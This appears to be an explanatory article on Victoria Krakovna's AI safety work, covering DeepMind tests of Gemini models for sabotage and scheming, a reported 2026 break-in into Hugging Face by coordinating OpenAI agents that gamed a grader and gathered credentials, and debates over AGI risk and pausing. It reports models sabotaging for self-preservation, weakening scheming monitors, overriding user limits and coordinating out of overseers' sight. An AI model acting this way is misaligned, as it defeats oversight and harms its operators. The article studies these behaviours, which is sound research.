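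In May 2026 Krakovna and her colleagues introduced two kinds of propensity evaluation, which test whether a model would sabotage its own safeguards if it had the opportunity. One kind covers many simulated situations, and the other covers a smaller number of realistic ones.

### Gram

Gram (Gauging Realistic Agentic Misbehavior) is an automated system for the first kind of test. One AI model, the auditor, simulates the environment in which a Gemini model works as a coding or research agent. The team wrote 17 starting scenarios. In some, a misaligned model would have a reason to protect itself or gain power. In others, sabotage would help with a legitimate task, but the user clearly would not want it.

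The team built Gram on Petri, an older auditing system that they thought pushed models too hard. Petri's auditor is meant to bring out particular behaviors, and it sometimes writes the start of the model's answer with misaligned reasoning. If the model continues in the same way, that is poor evidence of what it would do on its own. Gram therefore has a neutral setting, where the auditor only simulates the situation and observes, and a separate red-teaming setting that works more like Petri.

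Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of the simulated scenarios, and in up to 8 percent with the red-teaming auditor. Gemini 3 models produced noticeably more reasoning related to scheming than Gemini 2.5 models did. When a reader asked whether the Gemini 3 models were more capable, less aligned or more willing to play a role, one of the researchers thought the difference came from a mix of all three.

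The team traced most of the sabotage to two causes. In some cases the model recognized that a scenario was fictional and played the part of a misaligned AI. In others it pursued its assigned goal too eagerly and overrode limits the user had left unstated, a tendency that seemed stronger in more capable models. Neither cause requires the model to have a hidden goal of its own, although an overeager agent can still do real damage.

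In one scenario, the rate of sabotage depended heavily on wording. A Gemini model had to summarize a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing the model, and it sometimes acted to preserve itself. The team had another AI agent, the "investigator", rebuild the scenario in a fixed form and then change one feature at a time. Sabotage occurred in 6.2 percent of runs when the scenario included a sentence about wiping the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), and in 0.2 percent when that sentence was removed. The rate fell further when the investigator also removed language describing the model as a powerful agentic AI in a sandboxed environment (a sealed-off space for running code).

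A model with a firm goal of survival might be expected to react to the recommendation in the spreadsheet with or without a vivid threat, so the drop makes the misbehavior look more like a response to a cue. One of the researchers did not find this very comforting, because people will not manage to avoid every phrase that triggers bad behavior, and a model that is too sensitive to such phrases is, in effect, misaligned. The experiment can help establish whether the misbehavior comes from a persistent drive or is sporadic and uncoordinated.

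### Honeypots

The second kind of test, the honeypot evaluation, tries to replace the fictional scenario with a realistic task containing an opportunity for misconduct that an aligned model would have no reason to take. Krakovna would not apply the term to a well-known test of whether a model resorts to blackmail, because that scenario is unrealistic and threatens the model instead of offering it an opportunity. In her view, failing a true honeypot should be a strong sign of misalignment.

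The team used real code from Google's internal alignment research and planted no weaknesses in it. In one setup, the model reviewed a series of changes to safety software, fixed bugs and proposed improvements. In the other, it worked as a coding agent on tasks such as adding a feature. One task included an upgrade to the model that Google uses to detect scheming. A misaligned model might try to weaken this software because it monitors models like itself, whereas an ordinary reviewer would just check the upgrade.

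The researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 3.0 Pro Preview and 3.0 Flash. They ran each model with and without added instructions. Some instructions gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models. Others, which they called agency prompts, encouraged it to think about its situation or to pursue goals more actively.

No model schemed without added instructions. With an agency prompt but no hidden goal, scheming was rare, appearing with only two of the ten prompts and only in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. That model needed less encouragement than the others and more readily took risks and played a role, while 3.0 Pro Preview often ignored the instructions.

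A result of zero is informative only if the test can detect scheming, so the team gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both a hidden goal and an agency prompt. On every honeypot, it schemed and sabotaged more often than in the baseline settings. The tests can therefore detect a model that pursues a goal its user did not ask for, at least when somebody has supplied the goal. Across all the models, the rates were highest on tasks involving the software that monitors for scheming, where a misaligned model would have most to gain. The researchers concluded that current Gemini models do not appear to be coherently misaligned, though prompts can lead them into sophisticated scheming.

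### Did the models know it was a test?

A model might behave well only because it recognizes a test. In Gram, evaluation awareness usually made Gemini act more safely. But sometimes the model decided that the scenario was testing its ability to deceive, and that it should pass. Similarly, in the honeypots, models schemed more when they assumed that someone was testing them for scheming or expected them to value self-preservation. Evaluation awareness can therefore raise or lower the measured rate of misbehavior.

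The team reported low awareness in the honeypots and said the added prompts caused most of it. One reader doubted this because the UK AI Security Institute had found much higher awareness in similar tests, partly by showing a model two records, one from a test and one from ordinary use, and asking which was which. The reader asked whether DeepMind had tried this comparison.

DeepMind had not asked Gemini to pick the test out of a pair. One of the researchers expected that doing so would give higher numbers for Gemini too, but considered those numbers an upper limit, perhaps a loose one. Picking the test out of a pair is much easier than noticing during a task that it is a test. Krakovna gave two reasons why awareness might be higher in the institute's tests even without such a question. First, the institute had adapted outside code to resemble Anthropic's, whereas DeepMind used Google's own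 code directly. Second, Anthropic's Claude models are more aware of evaluations than Gemini models.

The first reply is fair, but a loose upper limit still leaves the true rate unknown, and a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. The paired comparison would at least show how much there is for a model to notice. The researcher who replied to the objection agreed that the comparison was a useful check on realism.

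### The Hugging Face break-in

A group of AI agents misbehaved on a much larger scale in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was running the agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, not a test of scheming. In a LessWrong post later that year, Krakovna wrote that about a thousand agents had coordinated on an improvised message board and carried out an elaborate series of exploits to figure out how the evaluation's grader worked. A later group of agents found the old message board.

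OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises examining the agents' behavior. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

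Most of the activity came from what the investigators called the "highly-persistent internal model". They attributed roughly 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents gave other reasons for their actions, such as finding solutions to particular tasks or, as Redwood Research reported, obtaining shared infrastructure and credentials. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, according to OpenAI, and the compromise of the company's own systems continued after July 13, when the investigators' data ended.

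In 2023 Krakovna thought AI systems were not goal-directed enough to show real power-seeking. Agents that work together for days and collect credentials and infrastructure along the way are much harder to describe as following a simple habit. Their goal was still closely tied to their evaluation. One would expect a system trained to score well to take an interest in how the grader works, so the break-in looks more like large-scale specification gaming than the work of agents with a secret long-term plan. But the consensus threat model never required an unusual goal, and these agents pursued theirs by taking resources nobody had given them.

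## Krakovna's estimates of risk and views on pausing AI

In August 2022, a few months before the DeepMind team published its consensus threat model, Krakovna asked members of the team what they thought of a much bleaker account, "AGI Ruin" by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. It lists 43 arguments for expecting AGI to kill everyone by default. The team accepted many of them. The sharpest disagreement was over what people could do in response, the same question behind Krakovna's later change of mind about pausing AI.

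### The survey on "AGI ruin"

Eight people answered, about a third of the 20 to 25 whom Krakovna counted on DeepMind's two alignment teams at around that time. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), Krakovna published their ratings, which ran from "agree" through "mostly agree", "unclear" and "mostly disagree" to "disagree", along with unsigned comments. They agreed most with these nine arguments:

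- Human ability is not an upper limit for AI.
- A sufficiently powerful unaligned system could easily take over.
- A system that can solve the problems people want solved can also solve problems they would rather it didn't.
- Some problems may first appear only when a system is already dangerous.
- Training a system on an exact, simple objective does not make it pursue that objective.
- There is no reliable signal of whether an output is aligned.
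- Accepting correction does not come naturally to a system that plans toward outcomes.
- A powerful AI will consider options that people cannot foresee.
- Human operators are a weak point in any attempt to contain an AI.

Respondents often accepted a statement but doubted that it made AGI much more dangerous. For example, one mostly agreed that some problems appear only in dangerous settings, but called this "misleadingly true" because researchers can create similar examples beforehand. Many such answers were in the middle of the scale. Krakovna thought two ratings would have been better, one for the statement and one for what it implies about risk. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence that the team shared Yudkowsky's pessimism.

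The respondents disagreed most with four arguments. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could train people to notice deadly problems without being told about them. Most of the team thought researchers could make progress without coming up with every argument themselves, and one respondent said that any existing research field was a counterexample. The team also rejected the claim that a world that was going to survive would probably already have a plan. Yudkowsky thought people confused building an AI that accepts correction with building one that acts independently on humanity's behalf. The team saw little of this confusion and was working on the first kind. The fourth disagreement was over pivotal acts.

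### Does someone have to carry out a pivotal act?

A pivotal act is a single decisive action by a small group that prevents anyone else from deploying unaligned advanced AI. Yudkowsky's example, which he did not recommend, was destroying the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI.

Building a safe AGI does not by itself protect anyone, because a less careful developer can still build an unsafe one. Yudkowsky thought the world could not simply decide not to build AGI, and that a weak AI system could not prevent others from building it. A careful developer would therefore have to use its AGI to stop them, which is called a pivotal act. But an AGI powerful enough to do that can also kill everyone, so its alignment has to work on the first critical try.

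The DeepMind team agreed that the period of acute danger has to end, but did not agree that a few people have to end it with a single action. Some respondents thought people could end it by cooperating, perhaps with help from narrow AI (systems with a limited range of abilities). One thought that even an AGI would be better used to explain the risks, improve regulation or advance alignment research. The same respondent objected to the idea of a tiny group being responsible for saving the world. To this respondent, it seemed closer to the truth that a tiny group wants to build a tremendously ambitious AGI, and that most people would support building more limited systems instead.

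Answering a reader, Krakovna said the main disagreement was about the facts, since most of the team thought a pivotal act was unlikely to be necessary. They also had ethical objections, including those in an essay by Andrew Critch. Krakovna thought deploying an AGI to stop everyone else from deploying one would itself be very risky.

Much of the team's alternative to a pivotal act depends on whether cooperation is possible. Respondents sometimes accepted Yudkowsky's other steps only on the assumption that it isn't. One expected a worldwide agreement to be very difficult but thought that Western AI companies could cooperate, which might provide more time or even be enough. Another said that extreme things can happen in global politics in extreme enough circumstances.

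### Looking back after 2023

Krakovna reviewed these disagreements after a year in which AI risk had become a prominent political issue. She was somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation than a year earlier, because governance had progressed a lot and many more people had endorsed concern about the risks. Researchers had also begun to design concrete tests of dangerous capabilities, though she thought it was not yet clear how well those tests measured what mattered.

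Another question was whether AI systems would become useful for alignment research before they became good at deception. If they do, researchers can get their help while the systems' work is still fairly easy to check. Krakovna thought deception and manipulation were so far lagging a bit behind useful skills such as writing evaluations and critiques, but she added that this could change. Her remark that language models planned surprisingly little toward outcomes also comes from this review, though the 2026 Hugging Face break-in has made it less reassuring.

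Krakovna had not rerun the survey. She guessed that the overall pattern of agreement still held, or had shifted somewhat toward disagreement with Yudkowsky. She had hoped other groups would run it too. A few people asked for the template, but apparently no other group ran the survey. By then the team was working on basically everything proposed in the 2022 post, including cooperation to avoid unaligned AGI, better monitoring of capabilities, and interpretability.

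### How likely is catastrophe?

In a comment on an August 2022 overview of alignment research, Krakovna put DeepMind's alignment team in the "fairly hard" category for the difficulty of alignment, which meant a 10 to 50 percent probability of doom. In the interview with AI Impacts, she personally estimated a chance of around 10 percent that AI would cause extinction in the next 15 years.

Krakovna could have held both views at the same time, so these numbers do not show that she became more optimistic. The range came from a category in which she placed a whole team, while the 10 percent was her own view. The range also had no deadline, and "doom" often includes outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction within 15 years and a further 15 percent chance of doom after that would put the total at 25 percent, well inside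 the range.

Krakovna has made few clear statements about timelines. Her 15-year estimate implies that she thought AI might be capable of causing extinction before about 2040, but it is not a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

### From the 2023 letter to a later pause

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Krakovna signed the letter, which drew more than 30,000 signatures according to FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). FLI acknowledged in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that signing did not necessarily mean full agreement.

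Krakovna later wrote that the letter seemed "a bit premature". She was commenting on *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, a LessWrong post of September 19, 2025. In it, Ishual (Samuel Buteau) and Bagiński (2025) argued that many safety researchers at AI companies would prefer a ban on AGI to the current race and should say so publicly.

Krakovna agreed that racing to AGI is bad and that it would be good to coordinate not to do so, but in 2025 she doubted whether pushing for a pause at that point was an effective way to achieve this. She supported regulation that would make coordination easier, and had signed open letters on red lines for AI, an AI treaty and SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. In an earlier comment on Alex Turner's work on power-seeking, she had valued the work partly because it could convince AI researchers that alignment is hard, and so lay the groundwork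 for coordinating not to build AGI.

That position does not fit neatly into either of the two camps described by Max Tegmark, another co-founder of FLI. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Tegmark (2025) divided the community into people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who do not want to race at all. He wrote that the first camp tends to favor voluntary commitments by companies, and the second tends to favor binding safety standards like those for medicines. Krakovna opposed racing and supported regulation while working for one of the companies in the race. One commenter complained that Tegmark had overlooked a similar view, which holds that people should try for global coordination but also invest in safety in case coordination fails, and that a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone.

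### The case for waiting

Krakovna expected more solid evidence of misalignment in the next few years. Such evidence could change what is politically possible. In the 2022 survey, one respondent wrote that the conversation about AI risk would change dramatically if interpretability tools conclusively showed that an existing prototype was trying to kill people. Rohin Shah, who now leads AGI safety at Google DeepMind, told Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that he also expected to see problems coming, though he allowed for some risk that systems would behave differently once they were powerful enough to take over.

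That exception seriously weakens the case for waiting. A scheming model would try to hide the evidence, and a sharp left turn might leave little time to act on it. People might also fail to respond to evidence they do see. Krakovna was interested in how society handles gradually growing threats well before the pause debate. In May 2020, posting as Vika, she published possible lessons from the coronavirus pandemic for a slow AI takeoff, in which AI advances gradually enough to give people time to react.

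Krakovna also thought that a pause would probably be temporary, so it should come when researchers could make the best use of it. In a later pause, they might be able to use AI systems that do alignment research. Researchers in 2023 would have had to spend the six months with much weaker tools. But an AI system that is good at alignment research may well also be good at research that makes AI more capable, so waiting for such systems means allowing developers to get closer to the danger.

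Benjamin Schmidt, who co-leads the campaign group PauseAI Germany, argues that each new model shortens the path to superintelligence and makes a pause more restrictive and more difficult. He also worries about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI takes over more of what they do. Society has not yet fully adopted the AI that already exists, so this loss of influence could continue for years even without new models. On this view, Krakovna's later pause might rest on better evidence but be harder to impose.

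Her third reason was that people may stop listening if they hear repeated early calls for a pause and nothing happens, and campaigners may use up political will that they will need later. One of the post's authors basically agreed that the 2023 letter was premature, but distinguished between demanding an immediate pause and saying clearly that an agreement to stop the race would be better than the current path. The author compared the latter to a one-sentence statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That statement set no deadline, so it can't prove a false alarm, and it is still useful for convincing policymakers that experts are worried.

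This is a good answer to the worry about crying wolf, and Krakovna's own comment already came close to such a statement. The author also thought that signing sufficiently clear open letters counted as taking a public stance. A participant in the same discussion thought that saying only that there are catastrophic risks was too weak, since a company could say the same while asking for more money or arguing that it should win the race.

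In the discussion under *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, a person who works on AI capabilities at Anthropic supported a global moratorium lasting decades. This person was about 70 percent confident that it would improve on the status quo, and 80 percent confident if it started later. They were not campaigning for a moratorium in 2025, but wanted to prepare to campaign for one after clearer warnings.

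### Influence from inside a company

Krakovna said she agreed with everything in a comment by Neel Nanda, a colleague at Google DeepMind. Nanda thought a ban on AGI was not remotely feasible politically and would probably be implemented badly. He also did not think alignment was so hard that every plan within the current approach was doomed. He expected that if he publicly called for a ban, he would either go unnoticed or lose influence inside the company, where he thought he could do more good.

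Nate Soares, whose sharp left turn argument Krakovna had analyzed in 2022, replied that such silence could be self-fulfilling. He argued that world leaders look to the companies for signs of danger, and if researchers there never say they would prefer everyone to stop, leaders may conclude that the race is acceptable. Nanda doubted that a few more researchers speaking out would make much difference when prominent scientists already had, but he was more sympathetic to changing opinion inside the companies.

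Safety researchers' influence there is uncertain. Krakovna had earlier used 20 percent as a rough chance that an alignment team at DeepMind or OpenAI could influence its own organization. DeepMind's team could make recommendations about projects but not shut them down. She doubted any team could have complete power over such projects, because people who wanted to run them could leave and start their own organization. That limit is an argument for rules that cover every company.

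Critics such as Ishual and Bagiński have also warned that researchers who join a company to improve safety may gradually adapt their views to justify staying. In a separate discussion, Krakovna acknowledged that cooperating with work on capabilities may somewhat distort safety researchers' judgment, and that the distortion could spread to outsiders who collaborate with them. This possible bias is a reason to look closely at the case for waiting, but it does not show that any step in the argument is wrong.

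### What would trigger a conditional pause?

Krakovna thought it would be much easier to get agreement on a conditional pause in the future than on an immediate, unconditional one. Under a conditional pause, developers agree in advance to stop if their systems reach some level of danger, and to continue only once they have shown that the danger is under control. More people can accept this because no one has to stop what they are doing today. It also avoids arguments about whether a system is truly intelligent, since the rule can depend on what the system can do. This fits the title of Krakovna's August 2023 post, "When discussing AI risks, talk about capabilities, not intelligence".

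People who want an earlier pause reply that pausing earlier leaves a larger margin for error. A condition for pausing helps only if a test detects the danger in time, and international agreements can take years to negotiate, so governments would have to start long before the evidence is complete. Krakovna's comment did not propose a particular threshold. The Hugging Face break-in less than a year later was the kind of evidence she had expected, but without a threshold agreed beforehand, people can accept that evidence and still disagree about whether it is time to pause.
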